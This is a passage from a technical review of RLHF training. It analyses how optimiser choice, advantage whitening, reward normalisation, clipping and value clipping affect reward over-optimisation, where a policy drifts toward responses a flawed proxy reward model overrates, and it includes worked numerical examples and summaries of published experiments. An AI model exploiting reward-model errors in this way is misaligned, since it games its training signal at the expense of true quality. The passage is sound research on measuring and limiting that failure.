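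Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the slowness in a repeated guessing game where the opponent plays one move for the first 40 per cent of rounds and the other move afterwards. They measured each learner's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with the best fixed move. For softmax gradient ascent, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when they tuned the step size for each game length. When they added a third move that always lost, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret stayed nearly constant for a learner that used the exponential update. By the time the opponent switched, the softmax learner had made the right move improbable, so that move's logit rose slowly.

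In RLHF the same slowness would hold back a rare exploit and a rare excellent answer alike.

Ordinary gradient ascent can also change the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy score, whereas the tilted policy keeps their initial ratio. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that if two responses share the highest score, ordinary gradient ascent keeps increasing the probability of the initially more common one relative to the other. This shift adds KL distance without adding proxy reward, much like the drift towards a stock phrase described earlier. It may raise or lower gold reward, depending on which response is better.

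### Three answers at the same distance

An invented example with only three possible answers is enough to show the effect on gold reward. The first answer is useless, the second is good, and the third is an exploit with the highest proxy reward but the lowest gold reward. The table compares policies at a KL distance of about 0.33 nats from the initial policy.

| | Useless | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean gold |
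|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Gold score | 0 | 1 | −2 | – | – |
| Initial policy | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Tilted policy | 0.235 | 0.686 | 0.079 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.205 | 0.786 | 0.009 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Highest possible gold | 0.214 | 0.786 | 0.000 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The tilted policy in the table has $\lambda = 1/1.5$. To compute it, we multiply the initial probabilities by $e^0$, $e^{1.5}$ and $e^3$, which gives 0.600, 1.748 and 0.201, and then divide each product by their sum, 2.549.

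For the ordinary gradient we can use a change of variables from Barzdukas and colleagues. Let $v_y = e^{-\theta_y}$, so that each probability is proportional to $1/v_y$. The gaps between these quantities then change in proportion to the gaps in reward:

$$v_{\text{good}} = v_{\text{useless}} + 0.897 - I, \qquad v_{\text{exploit}} = v_{\text{useless}} + 98.33 - 2I,$$

where $I$ starts at zero and grows throughout training. The rates of the three logits add up to zero, so the product of the three $v$ values stays at $1/(0.60\times0.39\times0.01)$, or about 427. At $I = 3.97$ the values are 4.16, 1.09 and 94.6, which gives the probabilities in the table.

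At the start, the exploit scores 1.59 above the average and the good answer 0.59 above it. The natural gradient raises their logits at those rates, so the exploit gains on the good answer from the first step. Ordinary gradient ascent multiplies each rate by the answer's probability, so the exploit's logit rises at a rate of 0.016 and the good answer's at 0.230. At a KL distance of 0.33 nats, the exploit is almost eight times as likely as at the start under the tilted policy, but slightly less likely under ordinary gradient ascent.

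Ordinary gradient ascent therefore gets less proxy reward but more gold reward at the same KL distance, and its gold reward is close to the highest any policy could have there. Someone who judged the two optimisers by their proxy–KL curves would prefer the tilted policy, even though it has 0.24 less gold reward. By the earlier identity, a proxy shortfall of 0.04 means the two policies are only 0.06 nats apart. Gold scores in the example span a range of 3, so by Pinsker's inequality the gold difference could have been up to 0.52.

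The gap widens as training continues. Gold reward peaks at 0.54 on the tilted path, at a distance of 0.24 nats, and at 0.99 on the ordinary path, at about 0.90 nats. At about 0.90 nats, the tilted policy's gold reward has fallen to 0.26. This difference at equal distance is a frontier shift by the definition used here.

The difference between the two paths does not last. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient ascent eventually drives the probability of every answer with less than the maximum reward towards zero, so both paths end at the exploit. By 2 nats their gold rewards are nearly equal, at −0.52 on the tilted path and −0.49 on the ordinary one. Ordinary gradient ascent takes about 90 times as long to reach 2 nats as to reach 0.33 nats, while natural-gradient ascent takes only two and a half times as long. An experimenter who watched the ordinary run against training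 steps would see a long plateau of high gold reward and might conclude that the run had avoided over-optimisation.

### How the result depends on the exploit

The next table repeats the comparison at 0.33 nats for different initial probabilities of the exploit. The good answer still starts at 0.39, and the useless answer has the remaining probability.

| Exploit's initial probability | Proxy, tilted | Proxy, ordinary | Gold, tilted | Gold, ordinary |
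|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 1.16 | 1.14 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| 0.20 | 1.41 | 1.41 | −0.72 | −0.78 |

If the exploit starts with probability 0.001, it is still rare on both paths at 0.33 nats, and the policies are nearly the same. Among these cases, ordinary gradient ascent has its largest advantage when the exploit starts at 0.05. At 0.20 it has a small disadvantage, because the exploit is common enough to raise the average proxy reward above 1 early in training, so the good answer scores below average. Ordinary gradient ascent then pushes the good answer down in proportion to its probability, which is still large.

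The advantage of moving slowly towards a rare answer also depends on the proxy overrating that answer by enough. With the original starting probabilities, the tilted policy does better whenever the rare answer's gold score is above about 1.43. If the gold score is 2, the proxy is right about every answer, and the tilted policy scores 0.84 against 0.80.

The example proves that a less efficient optimiser of the proxy can have more gold reward at the same KL distance. It doesn't show the size of the effect in a language model, where a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses and each update changes the probabilities of many of them at once. PPO also differs from both optimisers in the example because it works from noisy samples and limits its updates. Still, a training change could in principle raise gold reward by altering the path of optimisation. Gradient regularisation, covered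 in the section on training changes reported to improve true reward, is a candidate.

### Gold reward along the tilted path

For the tilted policy itself, Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in gold reward $g$ when training uses a proxy $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\ \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

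The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which the tilt multiplies each response's probability. In the three-answer example the factors are 0.39, 1.76 and 7.88, and the covariance is 0.16, which matches the rise in gold reward from 0.37 to 0.53. When gold and proxy are the same, the formula reduces to the earlier result that the reward gain equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the two KL divergences. (That sum is called the Jeffreys divergence. Here it is 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, and two thirds of 0.65 is the proxy gain of 0.43.)

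The formula depends only on the initial policy and the two reward models, so no stabiliser can change the gold–KL curve of an optimiser that stays on the tilted path.

The formula also shows why the proxy's mistakes matter more as $\lambda$ falls. If the proxy overrates a response by $\delta$ points, that response gets $e^{\delta/\lambda}$ times the weight it would have if the tilt used gold scores. The proxy overrates the exploit by 4 points, so at $\lambda = 1/1.5$ this factor is $e^6$, or about 400.

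Training a reward model on preference pairs can leave large errors of this kind uncorrected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset that compares web-search answers with each other and answers from memory with each other, but never across the two groups. Adding any constant to the scores of all the web-search answers therefore leaves every comparison unchanged. If the reward model overrates web-search answers by 1 point relative to answers from memory, a tilt with $\lambda = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of choosing one by $e^2$, or about 7.4, because of that error alone.

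### How far real PPO runs fall from the tilted path

PPO and GRPO fell well short of the limit when Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested them. For the safety task, they trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to draw out harmful answers. For the summarisation task, they trained the smaller Pythia-1B on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. The table gives the reward gain at the limit and the largest gains from best-of-N and from each run in the two sweeps. It covers only the KL distances for which they could estimate the limit.

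| | BeaverTails (up to 9.14 nats) | TL;DR (up to 7.96 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO runs, lowest to highest | 1.886 to 2.117 | 0.175 to 0.282 |
| PPO runs, lowest to highest | 0.918 to 2.084 | 0.011 to 0.214 |

Best-of-N reached more than 98 per cent of the limit on both tasks. PPO runs reached between 33 and 75 per cent on BeaverTails and between 3 and 55 per cent on TL;DR. Two of the PPO runs on TL;DR, including the best, had such noisy curves that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main comparison and instead plotted a run that reached 0.187.

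GRPO's shortfall is consistent with Liu's calculation that an idealised version of GRPO stays almost exactly on a tilted path. That calculation uses exact averages instead of samples, and its tilt applies to strategies shared by all prompts, whereas the limit in the table allows a separate tilt for every prompt. The earlier two-strategy illustration showed that separate tilts can be much more efficient.

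The spread among the PPO runs matters for stabilisers because it shows how much ordinary settings can change the outcome. The sweep varied the penalty coefficient, learning rate, batch size, sampling temperature and number of passes over each batch. Random variation probably explains only part of the spread, because two TL;DR runs with the same listed settings gained 0.147 and 0.157, a small gap compared with the full range. The settings also interact. On BeaverTails, a second pass over each batch lowered the gain from 2.084 to 1.698 in one pair of runs and raised it from 1.908 to 1.924 in another. The listed settings don't include advantage whitening or either kind of clipping, so the sweep doesn't test them directly.

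By the earlier identity, a PPO policy that earns less proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same KL distance must be a different policy, so its gold reward can differ too. The sweep can't show in which direction, because its scores come from the same reward model that training maximised, not from a separate gold model. A change that brings PPO's proxy reward closer to the tilted policy's may raise gold reward if some of PPO's KL distance came from random drift. The same change could lower gold reward if PPO had been less likely than the tilted policy to produce rare responses that the proxy overrates, as in the three-answer example.

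Researchers could test this mostly with existing methods, by also scoring the 10,000 samples per prompt from the initial policy with a gold model. They could then use the covariance formula to calculate the tilted policy's gold–KL curve, and plot PPO runs with and without a stabiliser against it. Best-of-N would approximate the curve with less computation, because it is so close to the limit that it must produce nearly the tilted policy, at least where $\lambda$ is not very small. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N and the tilted policy become equivalent for long responses in a simplified model where tokens are independent and their rewards add up.

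Such a test would cover only the early part of training. With $n$ samples per prompt, the estimated KL distance of the tilted policy cannot exceed $\log n$, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. The samples would also usually not include an exploit with an initial probability of one in a million, but a long PPO run might eventually find it.

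## Advantage whitening and reward normalisation

Advantage whitening rescales the advantages, which determine how strongly PPO pushes each token's probability up or down. In its simplest form, it mostly changes the speed of training. But several common variants also change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, or the relative weight of different prompts, and so can lead PPO to different policies.

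### One batch, step by step

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI result on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than twenty details of the implementation, whitening among them. The code takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the advantages in a batch and replaces each advantage $A_i$ with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}}.$$

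The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Suppose a batch has five tokens with advantages 4, 2, 1, 0 and −2. Their mean is 1. The squared deviations from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so $\sigma$ is 2.

| Advantage | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the mean | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Divided by σ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The tokens keep their order and relative spacing, but the token with an advantage of 1 no longer gets any push, and the token with an advantage of 0 now gets pushed down.

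### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting a constant from every advantage can make the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two answers with rewards 10 and 11. If PPO samples the better answer, the estimated gradient for that answer's logit is $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. If it samples the worse one, the estimate is $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. The average, 0.25, is correct, but each estimate alone is far off. After subtracting 10.5 from both rewards, the estimate is 0.25 whichever answer PPO samples.

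Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give the general rule that such a baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. The reason is that the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged if $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled response. A batch mean slightly violates this condition because each sample contributes to its own baseline. With $n$ independent samples, the expected gradient is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ but keeps its direction.

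The rule also assumes that nothing clips the update. PPO's ratio clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so shifting an advantage from 0 to −0.5 changes which updates the clip can limit. This effect should be small once the value network predicts well, because the advantages then average close to zero. The section on training changes reported to improve true reward also discusses errors in the sign of the advantage.

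### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing every advantage by $\sigma$ multiplies the policy gradient by $1/\sigma$ without changing its direction. If the steps are small, PPO then passes through the same policies at a different speed, as mirror ascent did when its step size varied.

Even the speed may hardly change, because most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by the learning rate times $m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$. Doubling all the gradients doubles both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so the factor of two cancels, apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$.

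Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$. A parameter with a steady gradient of $10^{-3}$ moves by 99 per cent of the learning rate, and doubling its gradient makes almost no difference. With a gradient of $10^{-6}$, it moves by 9 per cent, and doubling the gradient raises that to 17 per cent. Whitening can therefore speed up parameters with very small gradients.

Adam also can't cancel a factor that changes from batch to batch, because its averages cover many batches, so whitening still reduces the influence of batches with widely spread advantages. Late in training, when most real differences between responses have gone, whitening amplifies the remaining noise. The resulting drift could add KL distance without adding reward, although a decaying learning rate, like the one Huang and colleagues used, limits this drift.

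### Where the KL penalty enters

Whitening preserves the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty only if it rescales both by the same factor. Huang and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward at every token before computing advantages, so each advantage has a part from the reward model and a part from the penalty. Dividing by $\sigma$ scales both parts equally, which leaves the best trade-off unchanged.

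Other programs whiten the advantages and then add the penalty as a separate term in the loss. GRPO did this in its original form. The objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})\Big).$$

The effective coefficient is now $\beta\sigma$ instead of $\beta$. The next table applies this to the invented gold–KL curve from the section on gold-reward experiments, with $\beta = 0.05$ and the same rough estimate of where a penalised run stops.

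| σ | Effective coefficient | Stopping distance (nats) | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 36 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.14 |

All three runs lie on one gold–KL curve, so the frontier has not shifted. A team that turned whitening on, kept $\beta$ at 0.05 and compared final checkpoints would still see gold reward change. To compare fairly, it would have to divide $\beta$ by $\sigma$ in the whitened run.

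When the program rescales rewards instead of advantages, the effect also depends on whether it subtracts the KL penalty before or after rescaling. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two practices. In reward normalisation, the program estimates the mean and standard deviation of rewards under the initial policy and keeps them fixed during training. If it subtracts the penalty after normalising, the effective penalty coefficient is $\beta$ times that fixed standard deviation, so choosing a different $\beta$ completely undoes the change. In reward whitening, the program rescales each batch's per-token rewards after subtracting the penalty, so it scales reward and penalty by the same factor.

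Huang and colleagues normalise rewards by a shift alone, so that the human-written reference summaries score zero on average. A shift is harmless only if it applies to every response, but they also describe a rule that gives any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1. This rule penalises unfinished summaries as long as finished ones usually score above −1. If the reward model's scores were all 3 points lower, the rule could instead reward the policy for never finishing.

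### Reward whitening and length

The reward-whitening code that Huang and colleagues reproduce has another side effect. It restores the mean $\mu$ after whitening, so each per-token reward $r_t$ becomes $(r_t-\mu)/\sigma + \mu$. Unless $\sigma$ is 1, this adds a constant to every token's reward, and the total added is proportional to the response's length.

Suppose summaries are 30 tokens long, with an average score of 2, a standard deviation of 1 between scores, and a total KL penalty of 0.5. The reward model's score is added only at the last token, so the per-token rewards have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. The code turns each token's reward $r_t$ into $2.5r_t - 0.075$. On the original scale, this subtracts 0.03 points per token, so a summary that is 20 tokens longer needs a score 0.6 points higher to offset the extra deductions.

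Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening at three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The runs with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often. The per-token penalty might explain the shorter summaries if the program stops adding the constant when a summary ends, but they did not test this. They plotted win rate against model size and summary length but not KL distance, so their results don't show whether whitening changes the win rate at a given KL distance.

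### When each prompt has its own scale

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and normalises rewards within the group, so each prompt has its own $\sigma$. If the KL penalty is separate from the reward, each prompt then has its own effective KL coefficient.

If the scores of the initial policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting with coefficient $\lambda$ raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\lambda$, at a KL distance of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. Under per-prompt normalisation $\lambda$ equals $\beta\sigma$, so the gain is $\sigma/\beta$ and the KL distance is $1/(2\beta^2)$. Per-prompt normalisation therefore moves the policy equally far on every prompt, while a common coefficient moves it further on prompts where scores vary more.

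With $\beta = 0.25$, normalising gives a narrow prompt with $\sigma = 0.5$ an effective coefficient of 0.125, and a wide prompt with $\sigma = 2$ an effective coefficient of 0.5. The table compares this with a single coefficient of 0.364, which leads to the same average KL distance.

| | KL, narrow | Gain, narrow | KL, wide | Gain, wide | Mean KL | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coefficient | 0.9 | 0.69 | 15.1 | 10.98 | 8.0 | 5.83 |
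| Per-prompt σ | 8.0 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 5.00 |

The single coefficient gains more proxy reward because it is the exact optimum for that KL distance. Which method gains more gold reward depends on why the scores vary so much on the wide prompt. Suppose the proxy is accurate on the narrow prompt, so each point of proxy reward there brings a point of gold. If it is also accurate on the wide prompt, per-prompt normalisation gains 0.83 points less gold reward than the single coefficient at the same KL distance. If the variation on the wide prompt is entirely reward-model error, the single coefficient gains 0.34 points of gold on average and per-prompt normalisation gains 1.00. The two methods gain the same gold reward when each point of proxy reward on the wide prompt brings about 0.44 points of gold.

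Per-prompt normalisation can therefore shift the frontier in either direction, and it still affects the frontier when there is no KL penalty. In natural-gradient training without a penalty, normalisation would quadruple the speed on the narrow prompt relative to the speed on the wide one. Stopping that training at an average of 8 nats would give the same two policies as the second row of the table. But if the penalty is part of the reward, training eventually reaches the same tilted policy on each prompt as it would without normalisation, and only the order in which the prompts get there changes.

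The standard deviation $\sigma$ can also shrink during training, which weakens a separate penalty. Consider a prompt where every response scores 0 or 1, and half of the initial policy's responses score 1. Without normalisation, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 stops natural-gradient training once 88 per cent of responses score 1. With exact per-prompt normalisation, $\sigma$ falls towards zero as that share approaches 100 per cent. The reward term then grows faster than the penalty term, and for any coefficient below about 1.5 the policy keeps changing until every response scores 1. If the score comes from a flawed proxy, the penalty will not stop over-optimisation on that prompt. Real groups limit how far $\sigma$ falls, because a group of 16 binary scores with a single failure has a standard deviation of 0.24, but the effective penalty can still fall by half.

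### Rewards with more than one part

Normalisation can also cancel the weights that developers give to different parts of a reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, encountered this problem when training reasoning models to give shorter answers to mathematical problems. Wrong answers received a reward of 0, while correct ones received between $1-\alpha$ and 1, with more for shorter answers, so $\alpha$ set the weight on brevity. They sampled eight responses per prompt and subtracted from each response's reward the average of the other seven, without dividing by a standard deviation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a standard mathematics test shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, with a loss of only 1 per cent in accuracy.

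Their calculation shows what division would have done. Suppose all responses to an easy prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has a normalised advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73.$$

The value of $\alpha$ cancels out on such prompts, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.05 to make brevity matter less has no effect.

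On a harder prompt, where half the responses are wrong, correctness accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortest correct response is only about 0.1 standard deviations above the average correct one. So the pressure towards brevity is about 16 times as strong on prompts the model always solves as on those it solves half the time.

When Arora and Zanette turned normalisation on, response length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy directly measures quality on these problems, so this is good evidence that normalising can do harm. It is weaker evidence about a frontier shift, because they compared the runs over the course of training. One of their unnormalised runs, with $\alpha = 0.4$, also shortened its answers rapidly and lost more accuracy than the others, so some of the damage may come from the speed of the change. A plot of accuracy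 against response length would help to separate the effect of speed from that of normalisation itself.

RLHF rewards can have the same problem if they add a length penalty or a safety score to the reward model's score. On prompts where the reward model's score barely varies, normalisation enlarges whichever part still varies.

### Clipping the normalised reward

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known early ablations of these tricks for language models, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. Under plain PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The over-optimised policy wrote longer, more predictable responses and moved far from the initial policy.

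Zheng and colleagues then tried several ways of rescaling the reward. Dividing it by a running standard deviation made no visible difference. Normalising it and clipping the result to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ made training steadier, as did doing the same to advantages. A larger $\delta$ let the policy move further and reach a higher proxy reward. With $\delta = 0.3$, training looked stable at first, but the measurements still drifted upwards, which they took as a sign that longer training would lead to the same collapse.

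Clipping, unlike whitening, changes which responses PPO prefers. If scores are normally distributed, about three quarters of them lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, so clipping at that distance gives most responses either the maximum or the minimum score. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the good answer and the exploit both hit the upper limit and gain probability at the same rate. At a KL distance of 0.33 nats, natural-gradient training on the clipped reward gives a gold reward of 0.74, against 0.53 for the tilted policy. The benefit lasts only until the good answer reaches a probability of about 84 per cent. Its normalised score then drops below the upper limit, and the exploit's probability starts to rise relative to the good answer's again.

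This is a possible frontier shift, but Zheng and colleagues' measurements can't show whether it happened in their runs.

| Experiment | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Proxy reward, KL distance, perplexity, response length, win rate against the initial policy |
| Reward and advantage normalisation and clipping | Training metrics, including proxy reward, KL distance and perplexity |
| Value clipping combined with the other tricks | Training metrics only |
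| Different KL penalty weights | Training metrics, including proxy reward and KL distance |
| The final recipe, PPO-max | Human and GPT-4 preference against the initial policy |

In the value-clipping runs, limiting the value network's updates conflicted with rescaling the advantages. Training converged either with reward scaling and value clipping, or with normalised and clipped rewards and advantages but no value clipping. Zheng and colleagues advised against mixing these tricks further. In the runs with different penalty weights, a weaker penalty led to a higher proxy reward and a larger KL distance, as would happen if the runs were moving along a single curve.

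PPO-max normalises and clips the reward using past means and variances, then subtracts the KL penalty, so the penalty's effective coefficient also depends on the spread of the reward scores. On harmlessness prompts in English, human raters preferred the PPO-max model's responses 62 per cent of the time and the initial policy's 5 per cent of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. The whole recipe therefore improved the model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation. Zheng and colleagues caution that they aimed for stability, which does not necessarily improve results.

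### Efficiency and final level

The largest comparison of normalisation methods comes from training on problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing training choices, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems. For each choice they fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems solved, $R$, after an amount of computation $C$:

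$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting level, $R_\infty$ the final level, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computation needed for half the total gain. The exponent $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. At four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, a run with $B = 1$ has made 80 per cent of its gain, and one with $B = 2$ has made 94 per cent. A training choice can therefore raise the final level, or let a run reach the same level with less computation.

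Khatri and colleagues compared normalising advantages by each prompt's standard deviation, normalising by the whole batch's, and not normalising. All three options performed similarly, and they chose the batch version because it was marginally better. They count normalisation among the choices that mainly change efficiency rather than final performance. By contrast, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised their baseline's final performance from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of their final recipe suggested an error of about 0.02.

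The finding may not carry over to RLHF. A program that checks answers makes few of the errors that cause over-optimisation, and there was no KL penalty for normalisation to weaken. Binary scores also limit how much the methods can differ. In Khatri and colleagues' groups of 16, a prompt's standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5 unless all the scores are equal, so per-prompt normalisation can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of about two at most. With a reward model, the standard deviation can vary much more between prompts. Khatri and colleagues also plot their results against computation, so two runs with the same final level could be at different KL distances.

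Whitening doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues' PPO implementation whitens advantages, yet two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model ended at KL distances of about 50 and 85 nats. These runs had higher penalised reward, but the judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. Some summaries ran words together without spaces.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares PPO with whitened advantages to a rival algorithm that has no equivalent step. Their reward–KL curves differed mostly by noise, but a language model acting as judge tended to prefer the rival's responses. That preference can't be attributed to whitening alone, because the test used only 32 prompts per dataset and the algorithms differ in much more than whitening.

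No published experiment appears to compare the gold-model scores of policies trained with and without advantage whitening at equal KL distance. Such an experiment would need at least three arms: no division, division by the batch's standard deviation, and division by each prompt's standard deviation. If the KL penalty is included in the reward, the first two should give nearly the same curve of gold score against KL distance. Per-prompt division is more likely to give a different curve, especially if the reward model is much less reliable on some prompts than on others.

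## Value clipping and ratio clipping

Value clipping slows changes in the value network, and ratio clipping limits how much one round of training changes a token's probability. Neither uses the initial policy, so neither directly limits the KL distance on a gold–KL curve, but both can change which policies PPO passes through.

### How value clipping works

After each batch, PPO trains the value network to predict the return, which is the reward that followed a given token minus any KL charges. Write $V$ for the network's current prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ for its prediction at the start of the round, and $\hat R$ for the return. Value clipping replaces the ordinary squared error with

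$$\max\left[(V-\hat R)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)-\hat R\big)^2\right].$$

Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the return is 1.5 and the band $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the network now predicts 0.9, the unclipped squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Clipping moves the prediction back to 0.7, which gives a squared error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The loss is the larger of the two, and it doesn't change if the prediction moves slightly, so the gradient is zero. This token therefore no longer pushes the prediction up, although 0.9 is still far below the return.

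If the return is 0.6 instead, the prediction has moved too far. The unclipped error is now larger than the clipped error (0.09 against 0.01), so the gradient pulls the prediction back down. The rule stops the network from moving quickly towards a return but still lets it correct an overshoot. A single large step or updates for other tokens can still carry a prediction outside the band.

The band is in the same units as the reward, so the effect of value clipping depends on the scale of the rewards. A network that starts at 0 and should predict 3 needs about 15 rounds if it moves 0.2 per round. Dividing all rewards by 10 lowers the target to 0.3, which takes only two rounds. This may help to explain why value clipping interacted with the rescaling tricks in Zheng and colleagues' runs.

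### How the value network affects the policy

A value network with its own parameters can influence the policy only through the advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many systems instead compute values with a small output layer on top of the policy model. The value loss can then also change layers that the policy uses to choose tokens, and value clipping removes part of that influence.

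PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let $s_t$ be the prompt and all tokens before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that token. GAE combines one-step surprises:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \kappa\,\delta_{t+1} + \kappa^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value after the last token is zero. We write $\kappa$ for the GAE parameter, which most papers call $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ already means the weight on KL distance here.

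When $\kappa = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the return minus $V(s_t)$. This prediction depends only on what came before the token, so it is a baseline like those in the previous section. A poor value network therefore makes the gradient noisier but does not change its expected direction.

When $\kappa$ is below 1, later predictions no longer cancel. Write $e(s)$ for the network's error, meaning its prediction minus the true expected return. The expected value of the estimate is

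$$A_t - e(s_t) + (1-\kappa)\left(\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+1})] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+2})] + \dots\right),$$

where $A_t$ is the true advantage. The term $-e(s_t)$ is again a harmless baseline. The remaining errors depend on which token the policy chose, so they bias the gradient.

Suppose every finished response scores 3, whatever its length, and the value network still predicts 0 everywhere, so no token is better than any other. GAE still gives a token with $m$ tokens to come an advantage of $3\kappa^m$. With $\kappa = 0.95$, the marker that ends the response gets 3, while a token with 20 more to come gets 1.08. The policy therefore learns to write shorter responses. If every response scored −3, it would learn to write longer ones.

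Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes PPO's updates if the value network's initialisation stays the same. Preference data can't determine this constant.

In the example, the bias disappears once the value network learns to predict 3, but value clipping delays that learning. Until then, the drift towards short responses adds KL distance without adding proxy reward. This drift would usually lower gold reward at a given KL distance, but could raise it if the proxy overrates long responses.

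A slow value network also undervalues behaviour the policy has just learned. Suppose a new style of answer scores 1.4 on average and the old style scores 1.0, but the network still predicts 0.8 throughout answers in the new style. For an early token in a long response, GAE with $\kappa = 0.95$ depends almost entirely on these later predictions, so the new style looks worse than the old one. This bias would slow PPO's progress towards both new exploits and real improvements.

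Value clipping could therefore change the shape of the gold–KL curve mainly through the bias. It could also do so through noise, because noisy updates can add KL distance without adding reward, even when their average direction is correct.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the GAE parameter $\kappa$ by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness with $\kappa$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at 1 and fell steadily as $\kappa$ fell, so in this setting bias from the value network reduced reward more than the extra noise did. The paper plotted the proxy reward, which training maximised, against training steps, so the result shows that this bias can slow progress on the proxy but not how it affects gold reward.

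Ahmadian and colleagues' results on response length are consistent with the invented example. On the same data, PPO's responses averaged 17 tokens, while those from vanilla policy gradient (PPO with $\kappa = 1$ and no clipping or probability ratios) averaged 39. They did not test whether errors in the value network caused the difference.

Value clipping should matter most when $\kappa$ is below 1 and rewards are large compared with the band, so an experiment with $\kappa = 1$ could easily miss its effect. GRPO and similar methods have no value network, so they have no value clipping to test.

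### How ratio clipping works

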